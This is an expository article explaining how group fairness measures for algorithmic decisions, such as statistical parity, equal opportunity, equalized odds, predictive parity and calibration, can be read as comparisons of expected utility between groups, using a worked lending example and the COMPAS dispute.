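# Group fairness measures as comparisons of expected utility between groups

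## Group fairness measures and expected utility: the basic concepts

Group fairness measures are statistics that compare how a decision system treats different demographic groups. A bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans might compare the share of women it approves with the share of men, or compare how often it rejects women and men who would have repaid. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven such measures and argues that at most one of them is a requirement of fairness. Since 2018, a number of economists, computer scientists and philosophers have interpreted these measures as comparisons of welfare, meaning how well off the decisions leave the members of each group.

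### Decisions, outcomes and base rates

The simplest decision system makes a yes-or-no decision about each person. These people, such as loan applicants, job candidates or defendants seeking bail, are called decision subjects. The decision d is 1 if it is favourable and 0 if it is unfavourable. The decision-maker would also like to know a yes-or-no fact about each person, called the outcome y. For a lender, y = 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and y = 0 if not. Since y is unknown when the decision is made, the lender relies on a prediction, which may come from software or a loan officer. Group fairness measures apply in the same way to both.

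Two possible decisions and two possible outcomes make four combinations. Take an invented lender with 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (d = 1, y = 1) | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, would not repay (d = 1, y = 0) | 8 | 14 |
| Rejected, would repay (d = 0, y = 1) | 12 | 6 |
| Rejected, would not repay (d = 0, y = 0) | 32 | 56 |
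| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

In group A, 60 of the 100 applicants would repay, and in group B only 30 would. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. We stipulate those outcomes here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* raises two questions about any difference in base rates: whether the data behind it are accurate, and what caused it. A group may repay less often because its members earn less, and they may earn less because of earlier injustice.

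### The four main measures

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group. The lender violates it by approving 56 applicants from group A and 38 from group B. The measure suits settings such as hiring or university admission, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected that a lender could satisfy statistical parity by approving good borrowers in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. They also objected that a lender with perfect foresight would violate it whenever base rates differ. In this example, such a lender would approve 60 people from group A and 30 from group B.

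Their own proposal compares people with the same repayment outcome. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan regardless of group. This chance is the true positive rate. The lender approves 48 of the 60 people who would repay in group A and 24 of the 30 in group B, which is 80% in each group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people who would *not* repay but still get a loan. The lender approves 8 of 40 such people in group A and 14 of 70 in group B, which is 20% in each group, so it meets equalized odds as well. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would always meet both criteria.

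Predictive parity starts from the decision and compares outcomes. It requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. The rationale, as Hedden explains, is that a positive prediction should carry the same evidential weight for members of either group. The lender's decisions do not satisfy predictive parity, since 48 of the 56 approved applicants in group A repay (about 86%), compared with 24 of the 38 in group B (about 63%).

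| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(d = 1) | 56% | 38% |
| Equal opportunity | P(d = 1, given y = 1) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | P(d = 1, given y = 1) and P(d = 1, given y = 0) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Predictive parity | P(y = 1, given d = 1) | 85.7% | 63.2% |

So the same lender's decisions pass two of the tests and fail the other two. Everything in the second table follows from the eight counts in the first. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious because they depend only on how decisions, outcomes and group membership occur together. Two lenders with the same counts get the same results, even if one reads every file carefully and the other acts on prejudice that happens to produce the same counts.

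The argument over which measure matters became prominent in 2016 because of COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to score criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica checked its scores for thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. About 60% of those rated as higher risk went on to commit new crimes, and that figure was the same for Black and white defendants. But Black defendants were twice as likely to be rated as higher risk and then not reoffend. ProPublica's complaint was about these error rates. In *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and was later renamed equivant, flatly rejected the conclusion of racial bias and based its defence on predictive parity. As Hellman summarises the dispute in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Northpointe started from the score and looked at what happened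 afterwards, while ProPublica started from what happened and looked back at the score.

The two sides could both be right about the numbers. In the Broward County data the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that with unequal base rates an imperfect tool cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates. (Readers who go back to that literature should watch the signs. A "positive" in the COMPAS case is a high-risk label, which is bad news for the defendant, whereas a positive decision on a loan is good news for the applicant.)

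### Utility and expected utility

None of the four measures contains any figure for how much a loan helps or harms the person who gets it. A utility function supplies one. It assigns a number to each situation a person might end up in, with higher numbers for better situations. For a yes-or-no system the natural version has the form u(d, y), one number for each row of the lender's table: how well off a decision subject is after decision d, given outcome y. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, write it as a single formula:

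u = u(1,1)·d·y + u(1,0)·d·(1 − y) + u(0,1)·(1 − d)·y + u(0,0)·(1 − d)·(1 − y)

For any person, three of the four products equal 0 and the other equals 1, so the formula gives the number assigned to that person's situation.

Theorists have long disagreed about what the numbers measure, though the arithmetic is the same on every view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now use it to mean preference, so that one outcome has more utility for you than another if you prefer it. The philosopher John Broome uses the word for what is objectively better, regardless of anyone's preferences.

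Expected utility is the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The encyclopedia's example is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking the umbrella is better. Suppose the utilities were instead 4 for taking the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it. The outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would now be better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. Utilities therefore have to represent how *much* better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Their scale can still be changed, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because multiplying every utility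 by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't affect which act has the higher expected utility.

The step from a walker to a group is short. Pick a member of the group at random. The expected utility of that draw is the average utility of the group's members, and this average is what "group welfare" will mean from here on. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a loan you can repay is worth 10, a loan you default on is worth −5 because it wrecks your credit record, and a rejection is worth 0. Then:

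- Group A: 0.48 × 10 + 0.08 × (−5) = 4.4
- Group B: 0.24 × 10 + 0.14 × (−5) = 1.7

The difference, 2.7, is the welfare gap under that utility function. Different numbers for the same decisions would give a different gap.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The subtraction in the last step assumes that a utility of 10 is the same amount of welfare for someone in group A as for someone in group B. If utility represents preferences, nothing guarantees this, because each person's numbers represent only that person's preferences, and no single set of preferences covers both Alice and Bob.

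*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) distinguishes comparing *differences* in utility (whether Alice would gain more from a concert ticket than Bob would) from comparing *levels* (whether Alice is better off than Bob). Utilitarianism, which ranks policies by the sum of everyone's utility, requires only comparisons of differences. Measuring a welfare gap also requires comparing levels, as the lender's figures show. If we add 2.7 to the utility of every outcome for every applicant in group B, no applicant's preferences change, and neither does the size of anyone's gain from a loan. A utilitarian who compares this lending policy with another for the same 200 people will reach the same verdict as before, because the addition raises both policies' totals equally. But the welfare gap disappears, because both groups are now at 4.4.

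Talking about a gap in utility therefore assumes a common zero point as well as a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this assumption cardinal measurability with full interpersonal comparability. Under it, we can rescale utilities only by multiplying everyone's by the same factor and adding the same constant to each.

Many economists have thought it unreasonable to compare different people's utility, on the ground that each of us has direct access to only one mind. Harsanyi replies that people make such comparisons all the time, by estimating what a given position would be worth to someone with a given temperament, education and history. These estimates are often wrong, but a judgement can be wrong without being meaningless, and he thinks philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty for ordinary goods and misfortunes. A loan is an ordinary good.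 But Harsanyi concedes that the errors will be worst when we judge people whose cultural and social background is very different from our own, as we may well do when comparing demographic groups. How hard the comparison is also depends on what one takes welfare to be. Private feelings are hard to compare, and resources are easier, though the same resources may do less for one person than for another.

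In the simplest form of their framework, Baumann and colleagues deal with the problem by stipulating a single utility function for every decision subject in every group, which makes utilities comparable. They also allow utilities to differ by group, or even by individual, but someone then has to determine those utilities and put them on one scale.

### The proposal

No single text founded the welfare interpretation of group fairness. Baumann and colleagues give a general version of it and say that its parts are not new. They credit Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, for example, with pointing out earlier that standard fairness measures correspond to comparisons of utility. Among later papers that take up the idea, *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) compares the consequences of decisions for each group rather than the shares of favourable decisions, *On the Societal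 Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) restates the proofs, and *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) treats the familiar parity measures as special cases of the general form.

The proposal is that each group fairness measure has a utility function, or a family of them, for which the measure indicates unfairness exactly when expected utility differs between the groups, or between the members of each group that the measure compares. The invented lender has an 18-point gap in approval rates, a gap of more than 22 points in the share of approved applicants who repay, and no gap in true or false positive rates. What, if anything, does a gap in one of these numbers imply about how well people fare?

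## How a fairness measure becomes a utility function

Once we choose a utility function, a single formula turns the lender's eight counts into a welfare gap. For one kind of utility function, that gap is the difference in approval rates.

### The gap formula

To compute a group's welfare, multiply the share of the group in each of the four cells by the utility of being in that cell, and add up the results. Subtracting group B's total from group A's gives

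welfare gap = sum over the four cells of [A's share − B's share] × u(d, y)

For the lender, the differences in shares are:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 0.48 | 0.24 | +0.24 |
| Approved, would not repay | 0.08 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Rejected, would repay | 0.12 | 0.06 | +0.06 |
| Rejected, would not repay | 0.32 | 0.56 | −0.24 |

The last column adds up to zero because each group's shares add up to 1. In *When fairness metrics fail*, Fadina and Schmidt (2024) also write the gap as utilities multiplied by differences in probability, and they use the zero sum to write it with three differences instead of four.

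Suppose a rejection is worth 0 to everybody. The bottom two rows then drop out and the gap is 0.24 × u(1,1) − 0.06 × u(1,0). If a loan is worth 1 to anyone who gets it, the gap is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18, which is the difference between the approval rates of 56% and 38%. If a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who repays and −1 to one who defaults, the gap is 0.30. If a default is twice as bad, at −2, the gap is 0.36.

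The lender's decisions are the same in all three calculations. The worse a default is, the further group B falls behind, because 14% of its applicants get loans that they will not repay, compared with 8% of group A's. With these counts, the gap would vanish only if a loan were worth four times as much to someone who defaults as to someone who repays.

### Statistical parity as a utility function

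Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, describe a regulator that wants a bank to treat two groups fairly. The regulator picks a utility function u and computes each group's welfare as

W(a) = E[u(X, A, Y) × c(X, A), given A = a]

where A is the applicant's group, X is everything else the bank can observe, Y is whether the applicant would repay, and c(X, A) is the probability that the bank approves such an applicant. The welfare-equalizing constraint is W(0) = W(1). This utility function is more flexible than u(d, y), since the value of a loan can also depend on things like how much money the applicant needs. A rejection always contributes 0, which Ben-Porat and colleagues justify by saying that everybody is at the same zero level before borrowing. They call u the *assumed* utility, because the regulator can't observe what loans are really worth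 to people and may get it wrong.

Statistical parity is the simplest special case, in which u = 1 for every approval. W(a) is then the average of c over group a, which is the group's approval rate. So the two groups have equal welfare if and only if they have equal approval rates.

Baumann and colleagues show that the values 1 and 0 are not essential. Let an approval be worth p and a rejection q, whatever the applicant's group and whether or not the applicant would repay. A group with approval rate r has welfare

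p × r + q × (1 − r) = q + (p − q) × r

When we subtract one group's welfare from the other's, the q at the front cancels, and the gap is the value of the decision, p − q, times the difference in approval rates. As long as p and q differ, the gap is zero exactly when statistical parity holds. If a loan is worth 50 units more than a rejection, the lender's 18-point difference in approval rates amounts to 9 units per person on average. If p and q were equal, the gap would be zero whatever the approval rates were, because nobody would have a reason to care about the decision.

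No other utility function of the form u(d, y) is equivalent to statistical parity. To see why, take any lender that approves both groups at the same rate. The differences in the two approved cells must then cancel, so call them x and −x. The same goes for the two rejected cells, with differences z and −z. The gap is

x × [u(1,1) − u(1,0)] + z × [u(0,1) − u(0,0)]

Lenders with equal approval rates can have many different values of x and z, so the gap is zero for all of them only if both brackets are zero. Anyone who thinks equal approval rates are enough to make two groups equally well off must therefore also think that a loan is as good for a person who will default as for one who will repay. This is implausible for most loans, but more plausible for a prize or a tax rebate.

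### Who proposed it

Economists used utility to think about fairness long before machine learning researchers did. Fadina and Schmidt trace the practice back at least to Kenneth Arrow's 1973 notes on John Rawls's theory of justice. In machine learning, Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) proposed fairness measures based on welfare functions from economics. They defended these measures with Rawls's idea of choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who you will turn out to be.

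Two teams then independently arrived at the equal-welfare condition: Ben-Porat and colleagues, and Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah. *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, which Hossain and colleagues presented at the 2020 Web Conference, starts from fair division, the branch of economics that studies how to split things like a cake or a rent bill. A division is *equitable* if everyone gets the same utility from their own share. A lender could meet this standard only by approving everybody, approving nobody, or giving every applicant the same odds. Hossain and colleagues therefore require only that the *average* utility be the same in each group, which they call group equitability. Both teams acknowledge that this is the same condition as the welfare-equalizing constraint. If the decision that everyone prefers has a utility of 1 and the other has a utility of 0, group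 equitability becomes statistical parity.

Specialists in fair division had mostly avoided such averages because different people's utility is hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues think the problem is less serious in machine learning, where utility can often stand for the chance of getting the preferred result or for an amount of money.

Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, defined group fairness in terms of the utilities of both the individual and the decision-maker, instead of predictions, so that the same definitions would also apply beyond yes-or-no classification. A later version appeared as *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, extended the idea from a single utility function to families of utility functions. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) starts from a utility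 function of outcome and decision, averages it within each group, and builds its fairness objective from those averages.

### The zero point, size and direction of the gap

Adding the same constant to all four utilities raises both groups' welfare by that constant and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Multiplying all four by a positive number multiplies the gap by that number. The choice of scale therefore doesn't affect whether the groups have equal welfare.

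Two equivalent utility scales can look different. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a hospital decides who gets a new cancer drug, and utility is measured in years of healthy life lost. The utility is 0 for a patient whom the drug cures without side effects, −0.4 for an untreated patient, and −0.8 for a treated patient with serious side effects. Adding 0.4 to each number and dividing by 0.4 gives 1, 0 and −1, the values we used for the lender when a default was as bad as a repaid loan was good. If the hospital's counts were the same as the lender's, the gap would be 0.12 healthy years per patient on the original scale and 0.30 on the new one.

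Adding the same amount to every utility can change the ratio of two groups' welfare, but not the difference. Rychener and colleagues mention the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. The lender's approval rates are 38% and 56%, a ratio of 68%, which fails. If an approval is worth 2 and a rejection 1, instead of 1 and 0, the gap in welfare is still 0.18, but the groups' welfare is now 1.38 and 1.56, a ratio of 88%, which passes. So comparing welfare by ratio makes sense only if zero utility has a specific meaning, such as having nothing at all.

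The size of a gap means little until someone has fixed the unit of utility. Fadina and Schmidt prove that if the groups' shares differ at all, some choice of utilities makes the gap as large as you like. So a regulator who tolerates a one-point difference in approval rates because it is "small" has not shown that the difference in welfare is small. If the utilities are bounded, the gap is at most three times the largest of the three probability differences in their formula, multiplied by the largest of the three utility differences. For the lender with utilities of 1, −1 and 0, this cautious bound is 1.44, almost five times the actual gap of 0.30.

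Multiplying the utilities by a negative number reverses the direction of the gap. If group A is selected at a rate 18 percentage points higher than group B, the difference favours group A when the decision is a loan and group B when it is a tax audit. Statistical parity requires only that the rates be equal, so it holds in the same cases whether the decision is a benefit or a burden. Determining which group a violation harms requires a utility function.

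### Families of utility functions

Some measures need more than one utility function. A representing family for a measure is a set of utility functions such that the measure is satisfied exactly when the welfare gap is zero for every function in the set. Adding functions to the family makes the measure stricter or leaves it unchanged, because a decision system with a zero welfare gap for every function in the larger set also has one for every function in the smaller set.

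With a yes-or-no decision and utilities that depend only on the decision, a larger family of utility functions adds nothing, since every such function is a constant plus a multiple of d. A larger family can matter when the decision is an amount, such as a salary. Suppose an algorithm pays everyone in group A $50,000, while half of group B get $40,000 and half get $60,000. If utility equals pay, there is no gap in average utility. But if people need $45,000 to get by, and utility is 1 for those who reach that level and 0 for everyone else, average utility is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. If we require a zero gap for every possible threshold, the whole distribution of pay has to be the same in both groups. Rychener and colleagues define statistical parity this way for decisions that come in amounts.

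A thought experiment motivates using a family of utility functions. In it, you judge the system before you are born, without knowing your group, your abilities or even your own utility function. You would want the gap in expected utility between groups to be small for every utility function you might turn out to have, so the measure of unfairness is the largest gap that any function in the family produces.

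Even when two families of utility functions give the same definition of perfect fairness, they can give different measures of unfairness. If group B's salaries change to $49,000 and $51,000, the largest gap over all thresholds stays at 0.5. But over all functions in which an extra dollar changes utility by at most one unit, the largest gap falls from 10,000 to 1,000, which fits the intuition that the second pay scheme is much less unequal. Rychener and colleagues conclude that there is no objective reason to prefer the threshold family, although the standard definition uses it.

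Taking the largest gap can select a utility function that few people have. The gap of 10,000 comes from a function that peaks at $50,000 and declines on both sides, so a raise from $50,000 to $60,000 makes you worse off. If we keep only the functions in which more pay is never worse, the largest gap is 5,000.

Hossain and colleagues consider an even wider range of utilities, in which each person may have different preferences, including about which decision is best. They scale each person's utilities to add up to 1 over the possible decisions. They show that if a system's designer knows nothing about these preferences, the only way to *guarantee* group equitability is to give everyone every possible decision with equal probability, so a lender would have to toss a coin for each applicant.

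For the lender, letting utility depend on the outcome y also enlarges the family. Every function u(d, y) is a constant plus multiples of d, y and d × y, so if the gap is zero for those three functions, it is zero for all of them. A zero gap for u = d is statistical parity, and a zero gap for u = y means equal base rates. The third function, u = d × y, counts only loans that the borrower repays, and its gap can be nonzero even when the other two are zero. For example, a lender might approve 50 of 100 applicants in each group, where 50 in each group would repay. If 45 of the approved applicants in group A would repay but only 30 in group B would, the first two gaps are zero and the third is 0.15.

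When all three gaps are zero, the groups have the same share of members in every cell, so decision and outcome are jointly independent of group. This is the strictest measure that utilities of the form u(d, y) can produce. Fadina and Schmidt prove that it rules out a welfare gap under any such utility function, but they consider it stricter than necessary. For a particular utility function, differences in one cell can offset differences in another, as they would for the lender if a loan were worth four times as much to a defaulter.

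### Why utility needs a baseline

If every utility must lie between 0 and 1, the lender's gap can be at most 0.30. The gap is largest when the utility is 1 in each cell that contains a larger share of group A than of group B, and 0 in each cell that contains a larger share of group B. The share of applicants who are approved and would repay is 0.24 higher in group A, and the share who are rejected and would repay is 0.06 higher, which add up to 0.30.

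The utility function that produces the 0.30 difference gives 1 to everyone who would repay and 0 to everyone else, whatever the lender decides. The 0.30 is therefore just the difference between the base rates of 60% and 30%, and it would be the same if the lender approved everyone or no one. People who can repay loans may well have better lives than people who can't, and if so the inequality is real, but this lender's decisions didn't cause it.

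To separate the two, choose a baseline and count only what the decision adds to it. If the baseline is that everyone gets rejected, the gap splits into two parts:

- The gap without any loans: 0.30 × [u(0,1) − u(0,0)]
- The gap in what loans add: 0.24 × [u(1,1) − u(0,1)] − 0.06 × [u(1,0) − u(0,0)]

As in the earlier example, a loan that the borrower repays has a utility of 10 and a default has a utility of −5. If rejected applicants who would have repaid now have a utility of 4, because they can borrow from a relative, and other rejected applicants have 0, the total gap in expected utility between the groups is 2.94. Of this, 1.20 would exist if nobody got a loan, and the loans add 1.74.

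The convention that a rejection is worth 0 therefore does more than set where the scale starts. Adding a constant can bring both rejection cells to 0 only if they were equal to begin with, and often they are not. Fadina and Schmidt point out that a student who could have completed a degree probably also has better prospects outside university than one who couldn't. Setting both cells to 0 anyway means either assuming that rejection leaves everyone equally well off or measuring gains over rejection instead of total welfare. Either can be reasonable, but the two give different gaps, so a claim that one group fares worse needs to state the baseline.

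If utility is measured as the gain over rejection, and is still limited to values between 0 and 1, the lender's largest possible gap is 0.24. It comes from a utility function that values a loan only if the borrower repays it. Unlike the gap of 0.30, this one would disappear if the lender stopped lending. But the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group, so the gap arises entirely because group A has twice as many of them.

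## Measures that compare only some members of each group

The lender's decisions satisfy equal opportunity, but the groups' expected utilities differ by 0.24 when only repaid loans count. This happens because equal opportunity compares true positive rates, which are ratios of two averages. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members who get a loan and would repay it, divided by the share who would repay if given one. Equalized odds and predictive parity also depend on ratios. Averaging the same utility function over all members of each group cannot reproduce any of these three measures.

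### Why one shared utility function is not enough

Suppose some function u(d, y) gave a zero welfare gap whenever equal opportunity held. Take two identical groups of 100 applicants, each with a base rate of 60%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The gap between them is zero under any utility function. Now change the second group in ways that leave its true positive rate equal to the first group's:

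1. Raise its false positive rate to 50%. Twelve more of its 40 bad borrowers (people who would not repay) now get loans, and its welfare changes by 0.12 × [u(1,0) − u(0,0)]. Equal opportunity still holds, so this change must be zero, and u(1,0) and u(0,0) must share one value, c.
2. Lower its base rate to 30%. Thirty good borrowers, of whom 24 had loans and 6 did not, give way to 30 bad borrowers with a utility of c each. For welfare to stay the same, 0.8 × u(1,1) + 0.2 × u(0,1) must equal c.
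3. Repeat the second step with a true positive rate of 50% in both groups. Now 0.5 × u(1,1) + 0.5 × u(0,1) must also equal c.

Both equations hold only if u(1,1) and u(0,1) also equal c. The function is then constant, so its gap is zero whatever the lender does, and it can never detect a violation. A representing family of such functions also fails, because every member would have to be constant.

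The third step rules out utility functions that work only at a fixed target rate. Suppose an approved good borrower has a utility of 1, a rejected good borrower −4, and every bad borrower 0. The gap between groups is zero whenever both true positive rates are exactly 80%, but not when both are 50% and base rates differ. A regulator with a target of 80% could still use this function by requiring each group's welfare to be zero, instead of only requiring the groups' welfare to be equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) uses the same method for predictive parity. If v is the required share of approved applicants who repay, an approval counts 1 − v when the borrower repays and −v when the borrower defaults, so each group averages zero exactly when it meets the target. But this tests each group against a fixed standard, while equal opportunity and predictive parity require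 only that the groups' rates be equal.

Similar arguments rule out a shared utility function for the other two measures. In the argument for equalized odds, the base rate varies while both error rates stay fixed. In the argument for predictive parity, the approval rate and the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid vary, while the repayment rate of approved applicants stays fixed.

### Comparing people with equal claims

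One solution is to average over only some members of each group. Baumann and colleagues introduce a *claim differentiator*, a feature that gives people different moral claims to the benefits of a decision, for example because of merit or need. They compare only people who are alike in that feature. For equal opportunity, the feature is the outcome y, and the comparison includes only people with y = 1. Hossain and colleagues need no new concept for this, because they let a regulator define groups in any way, including by true outcome. For example, the regulator can compare the good borrowers in group A with the good borrowers in group B.

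The average utility of a group's good borrowers is

u(0,1) + [u(1,1) − u(0,1)] × true positive rate

As with statistical parity, the first term cancels in the subtraction, so the gap equals the utility a loan adds for a good borrower times the difference in true positive rates. It is zero exactly when equal opportunity holds, provided that u(1,1) and u(0,1) differ and are the same for both groups. The utilities of bad borrowers can be anything. Baumann and colleagues at one point set both u(1,1) and u(0,1) to 1, but this is a misprint, because a loan would then add nothing for a good borrower, and their formal proposition requires the two utilities to differ.

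For predictive parity, the claim differentiator is the decision d, and only approved applicants count. Their average utility is

u(1,0) + [u(1,1) − u(1,0)] × share who repay

If a repaid loan is worth 10 and a default is worth −5, the average value per approved applicant is 7.9 in group A and 4.5 in group B. The gap of 3.4 is the 15-unit difference in value between a repaid loan and a default, multiplied by the 22.6-percentage-point difference in repayment rates.

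Baumann and colleagues extend this to other measures. The lender's figures show how much depends on who is in the comparison:

| Measure | People compared | Utilities that must differ | Rate in group A | Rate in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Would repay | u(1,1) and u(0,1) | 80% approved | 80% approved |
| False positive rate parity | Would not repay | u(1,0) and u(0,0) | 20% approved | 20% approved |
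| Predictive parity | Approved | u(1,1) and u(1,0) | 85.7% repay | 63.2% repay |
| False omission rate parity | Rejected | u(0,1) and u(0,0) | 27.3% would repay | 9.7% would repay |

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) similarly expresses equal opportunity and several other measures through selection rates in groups defined by both outcome and demographic features. It does so to derive the most accurate decision rules that satisfy these measures.

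The arithmetic works for any claim differentiator, so choosing one requires a moral argument. For equal opportunity in lending, the argument is that people who would repay have a claim to a loan and others do not. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) bases a related account of the same measures on what people deserve. Baumann and colleagues point out that a regulator who requires equal opportunity between men and women accepts that a loan is worth the same to every good borrower, that only good borrowers have a claim to one, and that what happens to defaulters doesn't matter.

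The last of these is hard to accept when defaults are harmful. Suppose the lender approved all 70 bad borrowers in group B and changed nothing else. Equal opportunity would still hold, but with the same utilities of 10 and −5, group B's welfare would fall from 1.7 to −1.1, so its members would on average be worse off than if none of them had received a loan.

Predictive parity is harder to justify in this way because its claim differentiator is approval, which is the decision we want to evaluate. Merit and need exist before the lender decides. Perhaps people who have taken on the same kind of debt have an equal claim not to be lent more than they can repay. That would be a reason to compare approved borrowers with each other, but it leaves out the applicants the lender turned away.

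### Giving each group its own scale

Ben-Porat and colleagues keep everyone in the average and rescale the utilities instead. An approved good borrower has a utility of 1 divided by their group's base rate, and everyone else has a utility of 0. That utility is 1.67 in group A, where the base rate is 60%, and 3.33 in group B, where it is 30%. Each group's welfare then equals its true positive rate, which is 0.48 × 1.67 = 0.8 for group A and 0.24 × 3.33 = 0.8 for group B.

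Dividing a group's total by its number of good borrowers gives the average per good borrower, so this is the same calculation as before, but with a different justification. The scaling makes 1 the most welfare a lender could give either group, which it would do by approving every good borrower. Each group's figure is therefore the share it received of the most it could have gained. Ben-Porat and colleagues call this "relative welfare", a common way for economists to make different groups' utilities comparable, and cite Kalai and Smorodinsky's 1975 work on bargaining.

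This is reasonable as a comparison of shares, but if we take the rescaled numbers as amounts of welfare, a loan is worth twice as much to a good borrower in group B as to one in group A. That could be true if people in group B had fewer other places to borrow, but the base rate doesn't measure that. If a recession halved group B's base rate to 15%, the value of a repaid loan would double to 6.67, even for borrowers whose circumstances hadn't changed. And a utilitarian with one loan left, choosing between an applicant from each group who were both certain to repay, would always have to give it to the one from group B.

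Comparing shares also hides a difference in amounts. Group B receives 80% of its possible gain, but its possible gain is half of group A's. Rescaling doesn't determine whether unequal base rates excuse that difference, which is a separate moral question.

Loans of different sizes need a further adjustment. Ben-Porat and colleagues multiply the utility of a repaid loan by m, the amount that the borrower needs. If we then divide by the group's average of y × m, welfare is the share of the money needed by good borrowers that the lender approves. (Their formula divides by the average of m alone, which doesn't reduce to equal opportunity when all loans are the same size.)

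We can also rescale utilities for predictive parity, this time by 1 divided by the group's *approval* rate. A repaid loan then counts as 1.79 in group A and 2.63 in group B. The groups' welfare is 0.857 and 0.632, which are the shares of approved applicants who repay.

This factor is much harder to defend because it depends on the approval rate, which the lender chooses, whereas a base rate is a fact about the applicants. If the lender approved 76 people in group B instead of 38, each repaid loan would count half as much, including the loans of people it had already approved. If it approved only one person in group B, and that person repaid, the loan would count 100 and the group's welfare would be 0.01 × 100 = 1, the highest possible. Group B would then count as better off than group A, even though 99 of its 100 applicants were rejected. A utility function is supposed to let us compare policies,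 but this one changes with the policy. Predictive parity can show whether approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, but it is a poor measure of how well the groups fare.

### Equalized odds and calibration

Equalized odds compares good borrowers across groups and bad borrowers across groups, and requires both gaps to be zero. The same utility function can be used for both comparisons, as long as getting a loan changes the utility of each kind of borrower. The comparison of bad borrowers shows whether those in each group are equally likely to get a loan that harms them, if defaulting is worse than being rejected, or one that benefits them, if even a loan that ends in default is better than none.

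We can't replace the two gaps with their sum, because they might cancel out. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to a good borrower and 5 to a bad one, and group A's true positive rate is 5 points higher than group B's but its false positive rate is 10 points lower. The gaps are then 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero even though the lender treats both kinds of borrower differently depending on their group. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how best to combine the two gaps. Matsui Smola and Smola use the larger of the two differences in rates.

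Even when both gaps are zero, the groups' overall welfare can differ. With utilities of 10 and −5, the lender's good borrowers average 8 in each group and its bad borrowers average −1. Multiplying this difference of 9 by the 30-point difference in base rates gives the welfare gap of 2.7 that we found for this lender at the start. Under equalized odds, the whole gap comes from the different mix of good and bad borrowers in each group.

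Calibration applies to systems that produce a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, instead of a yes-or-no decision. It requires people with the same score to have the same repayment rate in both groups. In Baumann and colleagues' framework, the score is the claim differentiator, and utility is 1 for anyone who would repay and 0 for anyone else. Each score has its own welfare gap, so a ten-point scale like COMPAS's has ten gaps, and all of them must be zero. A stricter version also requires the repayment rate to equal the score, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay. Two groups could both fail this version even if their repayment rates were equal at every score, so it requires more than equality between groups.

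The utility function for calibration ignores the lender's decision. A good borrower counts as 1 even if rejected, so calibration compares how reliable people are, not how the lender's decisions affect their welfare. It comes closer to comparing welfare if the score sets the interest rate, since calibration then means that people who pay the same rate have the same average risk in each group. Baumann and colleagues also allow utilities that vary with the score.

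Matsui Smola and Smola write the stricter version as an infinite family of conditions. For every bounded function h of the score s, the average of (y − s) × h(s) must be zero in each group. We can think of each function as a betting system in which a ticket costs s and pays 1 if the applicant repays, and h(s) is the number of tickets to buy at that price. A score is calibrated in this sense if no betting system that uses only the score would make or lose money on average in either group.

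### Why the gaps cannot all be zero

When base rates differ, many of these gaps cannot all be zero at once. For a yes-or-no decision, a group's four shares add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. The base rate fixes one of these, so the lender can adjust two rates in each group. It can often equalize two rates across the groups, such as the approval rate and the true positive rate. Equalized odds already requires two equal rates, the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so the remaining rates depend on the base rate.

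For any utility function u(d, y), the welfare gap splits into three parts:

- Group A's base rate × the gap between good borrowers
- (1 − group A's base rate) × the gap between bad borrowers
- The difference in base rates × the difference between the average utilities of good and bad borrowers in group B

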